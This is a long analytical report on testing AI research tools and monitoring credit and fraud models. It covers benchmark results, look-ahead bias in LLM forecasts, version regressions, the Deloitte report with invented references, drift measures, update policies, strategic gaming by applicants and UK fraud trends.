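AllMind, which sells AI research software, also compares tests that grade whole research reports. On one of them, Deep FinResearch Bench, professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and AI systems scored 2.31. A tool that is good at finding figures may still write a weaker report than an analyst.

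Many mistakes come from misreading tables. A company's balance sheet usually shows two years side by side, often in thousands or millions, and later filings may restate the older figures. The health insurer Centene owed $1,592 million in premiums to be returned at the end of 2025, and $2,008 million a year earlier. A tool that read the wrong column would overstate the 2025 figure by 26%, and every ratio based on it would be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct. Vals AI reports scores by type of task, not type of error, so its results do not show how often this happens.

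The reference answer to another Centene question is open to dispute. The question was whether the company had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. American health insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. One model answered that Centene as a whole was above the minimum in both years, but that some of its local plans had paid rebates, including $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. The reference answer was that the company owed no rebate, and the model lost marks. Since insurers calculate these rebates separately in each state, the model's answer was arguably better.

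### Forecasts of a past the model remembers

Some analysts ask language models to predict share prices, profits or inflation, and test them on past years. If a model's training data covers those years, it may include the results the model is asked to predict. This is look-ahead bias, a form of the leakage that can also spoil tests of fraud and credit models.

Suppose a model has memorized what happened to 40% of the companies in a historical test and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right. It will score 40% + 0.5 × 60%, or 70%. It can't have memorized next year's results, so its accuracy on them will fall to 50%.

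Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested for such memory by asking a model for specific historical values of economic and financial variables. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced values from before its training cut-off almost exactly. Telling it to use only information from before a certain date did not prevent this, and neither did masking, which removes identifying details from the text.

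This evidence weakens the case for a common safeguard, which is to mask company names and dates. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, in a widely discussed study, removed both from financial statements before asking GPT-4 to predict changes in earnings, and reported that it did better than professional analysts. Removing the names is not enough to rule out memory, although the evidence on masking does not prove that GPT-4 remembered those companies. Results from after the training period therefore deserve far more weight than results from before it.

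*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* presents a statistical test of whether a model's apparent forecasting skill depends on memorization. Removing the suspect cases is harder, and *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) examines the limits of methods for detecting and filtering out memorized material. It also describes a Federal Reserve study in which models recalled the dates of economic announcements only roughly, sometimes missing them by several days. A model that dates events this imprecisely cannot reliably follow an instruction to ignore everything after a given day.

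Tests are safer when the model cannot answer from memory. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, argues that researchers can manage the problem through their choice of model and research design. One option is to use a model whose training ended before the test period begins. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further by having models estimate economic indicators before the official figures come out. An investment firm can do the same by recording a tool's forecasts for several months before investing based on them.

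### Repeated runs and new versions

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The differences can grow when the model searches for documents, because an early change in a search term may lead it to a different source.

Few published tests measure whether a model fails the same questions each time it is run. In *Finance Agent v2*, Vals AI runs every model three times and reports the average with its standard error, which shows only how much the total score varies. Two tools could both average 60% on 100 questions, even if one always got the same 60 right and the other had a 60% chance on every question. Over three runs, the second tool would get only about 22 questions right every time.

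The provider can also change the model. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave GPT-4 the same tests in March and June 2023 and found large differences in the results, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. For example, the June version had started adding descriptions to computer code that could disrupt the code. A firm that passes a model's output to other software could have a similar problem if the format changes, even if the content is still accurate.

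A new version of a model can perform worse than the one it replaces. In *Legal Research Bench*, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of the eight areas of law and the same in the eighth. In administrative and regulatory law, its score fell from 44% to 32%. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since several areas have few questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than 3.5 Flash in six areas but still lower in two. A firm that upgraded automatically would have had no warning of the changes in its own field. Firms can ask the provider to keep a fixed version available until they have tested the next one.

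### How Deloitte's checks failed

Poor checking can be expensive even when the errors are easy to find. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the Deloitte report mentioned earlier, which had cost it A$440,000 (about US$290,000). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the invented references and court quotation, according to Newsday (2025).

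The department's published emails show that it gave Deloitte until the end of the day to respond to the allegations. It later asked the firm to confirm that it would check every reference, and asked for a senior person's assurance that someone would verify the final report before the department received it (DEWR). *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes the corrected version, which removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte admitted that it had used AI and agreed to repay part of the fee.

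Anyone who had looked up the references before July would have found the invented ones. Rudge, quoted in NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*, said that Deloitte had often replaced a single fake reference with five or more new ones. That makes it doubtful that the original statements came from any particular source. A reviewer who finds an invented reference should therefore also ask what evidence the sentence was based on.

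### A test on the organization's own documents

Published benchmarks can help a firm choose which tools to try, but they use other people's questions and documents. A firm can build its own test from about 100 questions that its staff have already answered in finished work. Recent, confidential work is best because it is unlikely to be in the model's training data. Two experts should independently write or confirm each reference answer, and the firm should drop or rewrite any question they cannot agree on.

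The test set should include typical cases and hard ones, such as amended contracts, missing clauses, restated accounts and tables with unusual units. It also needs some questions that the documents do not answer, where the correct response is to say so. The firm then keeps the model version, instructions and documents the same and runs every question at least three times. Experts mark the answers without knowing which tool produced them and record every error by type.

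Next, the firm gives each type of error a cost, based on what would happen if the error got past the usual checks. The figures below are invented examples for two tools that each answered 100 questions three times.

| Error | Assumed cost | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | €50 | 12 | 3 |
| Claim its source does not support | €400 | 9 | 15 |
| Important omission | €2,000 | 6 | 12 |
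| Wrong figure | €1,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation | €500 | 9 | 3 |
| **Total errors** | | **42** | **39** |
| **Total cost** | | **€26,700** | **€37,650** |

Tool B makes fewer mistakes than Tool A but costs the firm 41% more, mainly because it omits important points twice as often. Invented sources cost the firm little only because it looks up every citation automatically. If it stopped, invented sources would cost more and Tool A might become the worse choice. Staff should answer some of the same questions without a tool, so that the firm can compare their errors with the tools' errors.

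The firm should also report how many questions each tool answered correctly in all three runs. Repeating a question measures the tool's consistency but does not enlarge the sample of questions. If a tool makes no serious error on any of the 100 questions, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. For a type of document where one such error could ruin a deal, the firm needs to test the tool on several hundred questions or have a lawyer read the original every time.

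## Detecting and correcting drift after deployment

A model that passed every test before launch can become unreliable later, even if nobody changes it. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about 35% of banks in a Bank of England survey in August 2020, a few months into the pandemic, had seen their machine-learning models perform worse. Only 26 banks took part, but they held around 88% of UK bank assets (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021).

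Bholat and colleagues think rising unemployment and relief on mortgage payments probably made the models perform worse, and say that banks had to recalibrate both machine-learning and traditional models. The survey did not measure how much worse the models had become. Retraining on data from those months would also have been risky, because a borrower whose bank has agreed to suspend payments does not fall behind. A new model could therefore have learned that losing a job hardly affects repayment.

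### A stable ranking with the wrong probabilities

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, examined how credit models perform as they get older. They trained three kinds of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans made in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 made in 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. They set their thresholds and rules for interpreting the results before looking at them.

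The models ranked the 2016 borrowers at least as well as those from 2013, with an AUC of 0.622 to 0.659 on the 2016 loans and 0.612 to 0.652 on 2013 loans held back from training. But the probabilities they predicted were much too low. The table shows the average calibration error across ten equal-sized bands of borrowers.

| On 2016 loans | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
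| AUC | 0.622 to 0.659 | the same |
| Calibration error | 7.1 to 8.1 percentage points | 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points |

To recalibrate a model, the researchers added one constant to the log-odds of every prediction, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and chose the constant that made the average prediction equal the 2016 default rate. Its approximate size follows from the two default rates:

ln(0.233 ÷ 0.767) − ln(0.156 ÷ 0.844) = −1.19 + 1.69 = 0.50.

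Adding 0.50 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65. A predicted risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1.65 to 9, a risk of about 15%. The ranking does not change, so the AUC stays the same.

A lender that kept using the old probabilities would charge too little. Suppose it makes one-year loans, recovers nothing from defaulters and has no other costs. To break even, it needs to charge about 11% interest when the risk of default is 10%, and about 18% when the risk is 15%. If it still charges 11% when the risk is 15%, it loses about €60 on every €1,000 it lends. It would also approve applicants it should reject. Using the earlier figures (a gain of €500 on a repaid loan and a loss of €5,000 on a default), it would expect to earn €115 from an applicant with a predicted risk of 7%. The true risk is 11%, so it would lose about €105 on average.

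Retraining would have improved the ranking very little. New models trained on 2016 loans had an AUC only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than the old models on the same test loans. This suggests that there was no large change in the relation between inputs and default, but the researchers could have missed a moderate one. They checked this by artificially changing some of the 2016 outcomes. Changing 4.6% of them produced no clear signal, and changing 9.2% produced one only for the random forests.

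It is also unclear whether LendingClub's borrowers had become riskier. The dataset leaves out loans that were still running when the data ended, and Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how many there were. For example, 156 of 1,000 loans might eventually default, a rate of 15.6%. If all 156 had defaulted by the time the data ended but only 514 of the other borrowers had finished repaying, the default rate among finished loans would be 156 of 670, or 23.3%. The missing loans would then account for the whole increase, and a lender that recalibrated to 23.3% would overstate every applicant's risk.

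A lender can avoid this mistake by comparing loans of the same age, for example by measuring the share of each year's loans in default 12 months after they began. A lender could not have made the researchers' correction in 2016, because it required outcomes of the 2016 loans that were not yet known. The researchers describe the correction only as a diagnosis.

### Measures for monitoring a model

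Outcomes arrive late, so most teams start by watching the inputs and the scores. The usual measure in lending is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides scores, or one input such as income, into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now (aᵢ) with the share when the model was built (eᵢ):

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ).

If a band that held 10% of applicants now holds 15%, it adds 0.05 × ln(1.5), or 0.020, to the population stability index (PSI). A band that shrinks from 10% to 5% adds 0.035. If five of ten bands grew and five shrank by these amounts, the PSI would be 0.27.

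*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a common rule of thumb that counts a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as drift, and raises the limit to 0.25 for credit. Neither limit is based on the cost of errors. The index gives a shift between two bands of very safe applicants the same weight as an equal shift across the approval threshold, although only the second affects who gets a loan.

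The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares old and new data without grouping values into bands. For every possible value, it compares the share of cases at or below that value in each dataset, and it reports the largest gap. If 40% of applicants in the old data earned €30,000 or less, 52% in the new data do, and the gap is no wider at any other income, the KS statistic is 0.12. The test then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.

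Once outcomes arrive, the team can track the errors themselves with a rolling rate, recalculated each month over the latest few months. Such rates vary by chance. Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans a month and its model predicts that 10% will default. If the model is right, the actual rate will fall between 8.7% and 11.3% in 95% of months. A team that investigates every month outside that range has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Widening the range to between 8% and 12% cuts this to about 3%, but a real rise to 11.5% would then trigger an alarm in only about a quarter of months. With a three-month rate and an equally strict limit (11.2%), the team would detect the same rise about 80% of the time, once the loans in all three months were made after the change.

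Some measures of error can rise even when the model has not become worse. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. In the LendingClub comparison, it rose by between 0.047 and 0.049 from 2013 to 2016. A forecast that gave every borrower the actual default rate for that year, p, would score p × (1 − p), which is 0.132 for 2013 and 0.179 for 2016. Its score would also rise by 0.047, even though it is perfectly calibrated in both years. A team that uses the Brier score should therefore compare it with the score of this forecast for the same period.

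### What tests on the inputs miss

Solozobov's earlier test on fraud data showed that measures based on inputs and scores miss a change that leaves the inputs as they were. The reason follows from the way Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, write the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

Without outcomes, a team observes only x. If P(x) stays the same, anything calculated from x, including the model's scores, will have the same distribution as before, even if P(y | x) changes. Suppose self-employed applicants become twice as likely to default, but just as many apply as before and their applications look the same. The PSI of every input and of the score will still be close to zero.

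Solozobov got the same result on about 1.37 million LendingClub loans. When he reversed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of a year's loans without changing the inputs, none of his four monitoring measures changed.

The same measures can also raise useless alarms. Solozobov trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and compared each later year with 2008.

| Year | Loans | PSI of scores | PSI of inputs |
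|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4,716 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2011 | 21,721 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| 2013 | 134,807 | 1.03 | 1.89 |
| 2016 | 297,651 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| 2018 | 63,539 | 0.76 | 1.96 |

The inputs were over the 0.25 limit in every year, and from 2012 all four measures stayed above their limits, so their alarms could no longer warn of a new problem. Solozobov calls this a stress test, since few lenders would keep a model for ten years without updating it. In his fraud data, which covered only six months, the PSI of the inputs stayed below 0.07. A lender can reduce the problem by comparing each period with the previous year as well as with the original data.

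In 2009 the inputs had already shifted a lot, but the scores had hardly changed. This can happen when the model gives little weight to the inputs that shifted, or when several shifts cancel out. A large shift in one input is therefore a reason to check the scores before changing the model.

Large samples create another kind of useless alarm. In a KS test on two samples of n cases each, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n). That threshold is about 6 percentage points with 1,000 cases in each sample, but only 0.2 points with a million. A payment company with millions of transactions will therefore find a significant difference between almost any two weeks. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues (2022) in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

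More powerful tests can flag more shifts that are too small to matter, which causes trouble if a team treats every detection as a problem. Tan and colleagues, who work at American Express, developed a faster test for very large datasets and tried it on simulated shifts as small as 0.03 standard deviations in each of 100 inputs. For incomes with a standard deviation of €20,000, that would be a change of €600. The team should decide in advance how large a shift would affect its decisions, and ignore smaller ones even if they are statistically significant.

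A team needs some outcomes to detect a change in P(y | x). A fraud team can investigate a random sample of recent payments straight away, and a lender can count how many new borrowers miss one of their first three repayments. Early missed repayments are an imperfect substitute for default, but they can show within months that a group of borrowers is doing worse than its scores predicted.

### How often to update a model

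Updating a model too often costs money and can introduce errors, while updating it too rarely leaves a bad model in place. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four update policies on about 1.35 million LendingClub loans. They trained a model on loans made before 2010 and evaluated it year by year from 2010 to 2018.

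One policy was never to update the model. Another was to recalibrate it every year on the previous year's outcomes, and a third was to retrain it every year on the latest three years of loans. The fourth was to update the model only when certain signals crossed a threshold. A moderate shift in the inputs led to recalibration if calibration was also poor, and a severe shift led to retraining. Over nine years, this policy resulted in one retraining and two recalibrations.

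| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered updating | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Instability is the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error. Costs are in arbitrary units, with 1 for a recalibration and 5 for a retraining, so one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7. The reported 12 would make sense if it included the model's first training, which was not counted for the policy of no updating.

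Rahman and Tabassum conclude that selective updating can be more stable than constant retraining at about a quarter of the cost. The evidence for greater stability is weak. The 95% intervals for instability almost entirely overlap (0.026 to 0.069 for triggered updating and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining), so the difference could easily be chance. The measure also counts improvements as instability, and when the researchers counted only changes for the worse, yearly retraining did better (0.014 against 0.017).

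They also chose the trigger thresholds by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years they used to compare the policies, which favours the triggered policy. They picked the winning combination for its smoothness, although a neighbouring one with one fewer recalibration had a calibration error of 2.6 points instead of 3.2. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities would probably prefer the neighbouring combination.

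The gain from retraining looks clearer, since the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.661. But the retrained models learned from far more loans as well as newer ones, because LendingClub was small before 2010, as Solozobov's counts show. Shoeibi and colleagues, whose original models were already trained on 134,804 loans, found that training on newer loans added about 0.013. Much of the benefit in the longer study may therefore have come from having more data. A lender whose first model had little data has good reason to retrain early, even without any sign of drift.

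Yearly recalibration lowered the average calibration error but made it vary more. It used isotonic regression, which can adjust probabilities along almost any rising curve, so it can fit one year's random variation and carry it into the next. Adjusting by a single constant, as in the 2013 to 2016 comparison, is less flexible but also less likely to do this.

All these results assume that a year's outcomes are complete when the next year begins, which is not true of loans. With a realistic delay, the recalibrated model would always correct for conditions a year or more in the past. This correction helps when default rates rise slowly. If they rise for a year and then fall, recalibration could raise everyone's predicted risk just as borrowers were recovering.

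### Corrupted data that looks like drift

A sudden shift in the inputs or a rise in errors may come from a software fault rather than a change in customers. Equifax (2022), one of the companies that calculate American credit scores, said that a coding issue on an old server had affected how it calculated some scores between 17 March and 6 April 2022. The information in consumers' credit reports had not changed. The fault was in the software that uses those reports to calculate inputs for the scoring formula, such as the number of recent credit inquiries or the age of a person's oldest account. Inman (2022) describes a trade-press report, based on an anonymous source, that some of these inputs were wrong.

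KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* describes an alert from the housing agency Freddie Mac that about 12% of the scores released in that period may have been incorrect. Most of the errors were small. According to Inman, about 9% of scores were wrong by 10 points or less, and under 1% were wrong by more than 20. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a shift of 25 points or more, and only a small number may have received a different credit decision. That last estimate comes from the company responsible for the errors, which did not make the lenders' decisions.

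Retraining would have been a mistake because neither the borrowers nor the scoring formula had drifted. If a lender had retrained its own model on the faulty scores, the model would have incorporated a false relation between scores and default that remained after Equifax fixed the server. The PSI might not have revealed the fault, because the errors could raise or lower a score and many of them would have cancelled out in the overall distribution.

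Checks on individual records are better at finding this kind of fault. A person's oldest account normally gets one month older every month, so a lender can look for customers whose oldest account has become younger. It can also use separate software to recalculate a few hundred values each day from the original records and compare the results.

Sadeghian and colleagues, whose framework for responding to drift covers corrupted data, check each input for several signs of damage:

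- an average or variance more than three standard deviations from its historical level;
- too many missing values;
- one value repeated for much longer than it ever was in clean data;
- an unusual amount of change from one case to the next, which can reveal shuffled records even when the average is normal.

They update the historical levels only with data that has passed the checks. Otherwise the software would gradually start treating corrupted values as normal. A crisis can also push an input far outside its usual range, so a failed check should start an investigation. If the original documents confirm the unusual values, the change is real.

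Equifax fixed the fault on 6 April, but Freddie Mac issued its alert on 1 June and Equifax made its public statement on 2 August. A lender therefore needs to keep the inputs and score behind every decision. When a supplier reports a fault months later, the lender can rerun the affected applications with corrected values and find the people it wrongly refused.

### Recalibrate, retrain, roll back or stop

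The table matches each finding to a response. Its entries on recalibration and retraining broadly follow the rules of Shoeibi and colleagues, who describe the link between diagnosis and response as conceptual guidance they have not tested.

| What the team finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Inputs are missing, frozen or contradict the original records | Repair the data; do not retrain |
| Ranking is steady but probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate |
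| Ranking has worsened, and a model trained on recent cases does clearly better | Retrain, then repeat the tests |
| Errors rose after the release of a new version | Roll back to the previous version |
| No available version stays within the error limits | Stop automatic decisions |

Shoeibi and colleagues count a fall of less than 0.02 in the AUC as steady and a calibration error above 5 percentage points as poor. These limits are rules of thumb, and a business should replace them with limits based on its own costs. At the prices in the earlier example, a 5-point error would badly distort decisions about applicants near the 9.1% threshold but wouldn't change decisions about those with a 40% risk.

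Recalibration is usually the easiest repair because it doesn't change how the model ranks applicants, but it does change who gets a loan if the lender keeps the same threshold. In the 2013 to 2016 example, a true risk of 9.1% corresponds to an old prediction of about 5.7%, so a lender that kept a 9.1% threshold would now refuse applicants whose old predictions were between 5.7% and 9.1%.

Sadeghian and colleagues retrain a model only when a statistical test has detected a change, outcomes are available for at least 70% of the cases in the new training period, and the current model has lost a set amount of accuracy. If only some of these conditions hold, the system alerts a person and keeps running without retraining. A retrained model handles 20% of cases at first and then all of them. The old model stays ready, and the system switches back to it if the new one is clearly less accurate, if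 the new one does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or if the inputs become corrupted during the trial.

To replace the old model for good, the new one has to win enough of the cases that only one of them gets right. If it wins w of these and loses l, the requirement is

(w − l) ÷ √(w + l) ≥ 1.

A new model with 60 wins and 45 losses scores 1.46 and replaces the old one, while a new model with 52 wins and 45 losses scores 0.71 and does not. The test is lenient, since a new model no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time. Fraud teams would also need to weight each win and loss by the money involved.

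The procedure is slow when outcomes take a long time to arrive, because the team has to wait for them once to collect training cases, again during the trial on 20% of cases and again during the trial on all of them. It takes at least 270 days if fraud reports take 90 days to arrive, and more than three years if a lender waits 12 months to see who defaults. Lenders will have to shorten it by testing the new model on recent past loans or by using early missed payments in place of defaults.

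Results from 13 data streams, five of them partly artificial, give only limited support to such an elaborate procedure. The researchers had predicted that it would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but they report that it sometimes did. When the cost of retraining was low, policies that retrained frequently did best. At higher costs, the procedure did better on four streams than periodic retraining, retraining after every detected change, or never updating, though only within a limited range of costs for each stream. At the lowest cost tested, where one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, dropping the trial stages improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. The trials are more likely to be worthwhile for a bank that needs weeks to validate each new model, because its retraining costs are much higher.

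Rolling back to the previous version helps only if the new version caused the problem. If the economy has changed, the previous version learned from even older data and will probably be worse. Rolling back can also fail if, for example, the company has deleted an input the old model needs. Running the previous version in the background on every case avoids this and gives the team a continuous comparison.

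Stopping use of a model is the right response when nobody can say how large its errors are. Zillow, an American property website, had been buying homes, renovating them and reselling them, which required it to forecast each home's price months ahead. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices" was far greater than the company had anticipated.

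This may not have been drift. The relation between a home's features and its later price may have changed, or the forecasts may always have been this uncertain while rising prices hid the mistakes. The company also mentioned limits on how many homes it could renovate and resell. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so it was buying homes about three times as fast as it was learning what they would sell for. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, or 8% of the average price of those it sold.

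At the time of the announcement, Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. A cap on the number of unsold homes would have limited the damage even if nobody had noticed that the forecasts were wrong. A lender can similarly limit its losses by capping the amount it lends through a new or newly retrained model until the first loan outcomes are known.

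## Fraudsters and applicants who adapt to the model

Applicants learn what a credit model rewards, and criminals notice which payments get through. These are responses to the model, unlike a recession, which raises defaults whichever credit model a lender uses. If the lender replaces its model, people start responding to the new one. A test on past cases cannot show how they will respond, because the people in those cases were reacting to the old model.

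### An applicant who can move one number

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game with two moves. In lending terms, the lender publishes a rule f that gives each applicant +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). An applicant whose true details are x can then present details y, at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses the y that gives the highest value of

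f(y) − c(x, y).

Approval is worth 2 more to an applicant than refusal, so a refused applicant changes their details whenever doing so would bring approval at a cost below 2. The lender aims to make decisions that are right for the applicants' original details.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with savings of €10,000 or more. It earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €5,000 on a default, as before.

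| True savings | Applicants | Default rate | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 or more | 400 | 3% | €335 |
| €5,000 to €10,000 | 300 | 12% | −€160 |
| Under €5,000 | 300 | 20% | −€600 |

If everyone shows their true savings, the lender expects to earn €134,000. Suppose approval is worth €200 to an applicant, and borrowing an extra €1,000 for a few weeks to show the lender costs €40. Anyone less than €5,000 short of the required savings will borrow the difference. The lender then approves 300 more people, its expected profit falls to €86,000, and the default rate among its borrowers rises from 3% to 6.9%.

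The lender can respond by raising the threshold to €15,000. People with less than €10,000 no longer find the change worthwhile, so the decisions are right again. But applicants with €10,000 to €15,000, whom the lender always wanted, now have to spend up to €200 each to look richer than they are.

This remedy works only if the lender knows roughly what the change costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for when each set of details has a fixed cost, however the person reached it. For costs in general, they proved that finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable. They tried their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were inaccurate. They modelled the spammers' costs, so the result does not show how real spammers would have reacted.

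### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as gaining an unintended advantage without being dishonest or breaking the rules. If a school favoured children from homes with many books, parents could fill an attic with unread books without improving their children's schoolwork. Paying off a debt is different because it can make a borrower less likely to default. Forging a payslip is illegal and does not change the borrower's ability to repay.

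A lender can tell gaming from improvement by comparing the default rates of borrowers who crossed the threshold just before applying and borrowers who had been above it for a year. In the savings example, a default rate of 12% in the first group would suggest gaming, and 3% would suggest improvement. A rate in between is harder to interpret, because people who manage to save may have been more careful to begin with.

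An earlier sign is that many applications fall just above the threshold and few fall just below it. The monitoring statistics in the previous section may not show this if the threshold falls inside one of their bands.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely. The American study of credit scores described earlier measured such an effect.

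Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the cases that arise while that model is in use. Retraining finds the settings θₜ₊₁ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ), the cases that arose under the previous model. The process settles when retraining returns the same model.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the true risk. When the model predicts 6%, 8.4% of the borrowers default. When the next version predicts 8.4%, 9.4% default, and over later versions the predictions settle at 10%. If each point added 1.2 points instead, the predictions would go from 6% to 13.2%, 21.8% and 32.2%, and keep rising.

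Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if

ε < γ ÷ β,

where ε is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model, and γ and β describe how sharply the error measure curves. For the squared error, the limit is 1, which is why 0.4 settles and 1.2 does not. Their proof also requires the error measure to be smooth and strongly curved. Without any one of these conditions, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, there is no guarantee that retraining will settle.

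Fraud can easily violate the condition on ε because criminals may react abruptly. If a model blocks most payments through one channel, criminals stop using it. The retrained model then finds little fraud there and lets payments through, so the criminals return. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar mathematical example, in which retraining alternates between two models forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) starts from the observation that a mixture of models can be stable. In the fraud example, that would mean always checking a random share of payments through the channel.

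*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. If part of the outcome does not depend on the model, a suitably constrained form of retraining moves towards that part even when the model's influence is very strong. The theorem concerns the direction of the model's settings, which in a simple linear score determines how applicants rank but not how high their predicted probabilities are. A lender would therefore still have to check calibration.

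A model that has settled can still do harm. In the first example, it predicts a 10% default rate and 10% of borrowers default, so it passes any calibration test. But four of those ten percentage points are defaults that happened only because the lender acted on the prediction.

### How fast and where fraud moves

*ARMS* (2020), a study of fraud rules, says that rules usually perform well when a company introduces them and then get worse, and that this problem is acute in fraud because criminals change their strategies. Field measurements of how fast the rules get worse are hard to find.

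*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) simulates criminals who watch which accounts a regulator freezes and change their behaviour in response. Detection, measured by PR-AUC, fell by an average of 13.7% over the two test periods with a fixed threshold, and by 1.2% with the study's proposed policy, which rewards early detection. Both figures depend on what the researchers allowed the criminals to do and how much they made it cost.

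The fraud system that Butler and colleagues built for Amazon adjusts the weight of its fraud indicators as criminals adapt. They report that losses fell visibly after the system was introduced, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a drop in fraud attempts.

UK Finance, which represents British banks and card companies, collects their figures in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). These show where fraud has grown and shrunk. The change for redirected payments is calculated from the report's totals.

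| Type of fraud in the UK | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Online, phone and mail-order card purchases | £423.5 million | +3% |
| Remote banking | £104.4 million | −27% |
| Customer tricked into paying the wrong account | £139 million | about −13% |
| Customer tricked by a dishonest seller, lover or investment scheme | £437 million | +35% |

Banks have tools against redirected payments, such as checking that the name on an account matches the one the customer typed. These checks do little when the customer intends to pay the criminal. Losses in the third row fell by about £21 million, while those in the fourth rose by about £113 million. Even if the whole £21 million had moved to the fourth row because criminals switched methods, it would explain less than a fifth of the rise. Some of the investment and romance frauds counted in 2025 also began years earlier.

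The average fraudulent remote card purchase fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. UK Finance says the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm payments have helped reduce the average loss, although criminals now trick customers into revealing them. Which?, the consumer organization, suggests that criminals may choose smaller payments to avoid banks' defences.

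Better blocking of large payments could also explain part of the fall in the average loss per case. UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money, so when a bank blocks more large payments, its average falls even if criminals attempt the same amounts. The share of attempted card fraud that banks stopped, by value, rose from 61% to 69% over the period. But better blocking alone would have reduced the number of cases, so criminals must also have made more attempts or had more success with small ones. A fraud team should therefore record the size of blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

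Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) also found that frauds were more frequent but smaller in early 2026. Firms told Open Banking Limited that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally.

### Forged documents and cloned voices

The largest reported case of AI-assisted loan fraud is still only suspected. *Why Commonwealth Bank’s $1 billion suspected loan fraud* (Walsh, 2026) cites press reports that the Australian bank suspected about A$1 billion in home loans had been obtained fraudulently, partly with AI-generated documents. Information Age's *AI heist CBA calls police over 1b loan fraud* reported that neither the bank nor the authorities had disclosed how AI might have been used.

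In August 2026, AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime agency, published the results of a wider investigation. *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* reports that data from ten banks pointed to potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent loans, with inflated incomes, misrepresented employment and invented business activity. That total is below the A$1 billion reported for one bank alone, so the two figures probably measure different things. Neither figure measures AI forgeries or losses. A borrower who lied about income may still repay, and the bank can sell the house if not.

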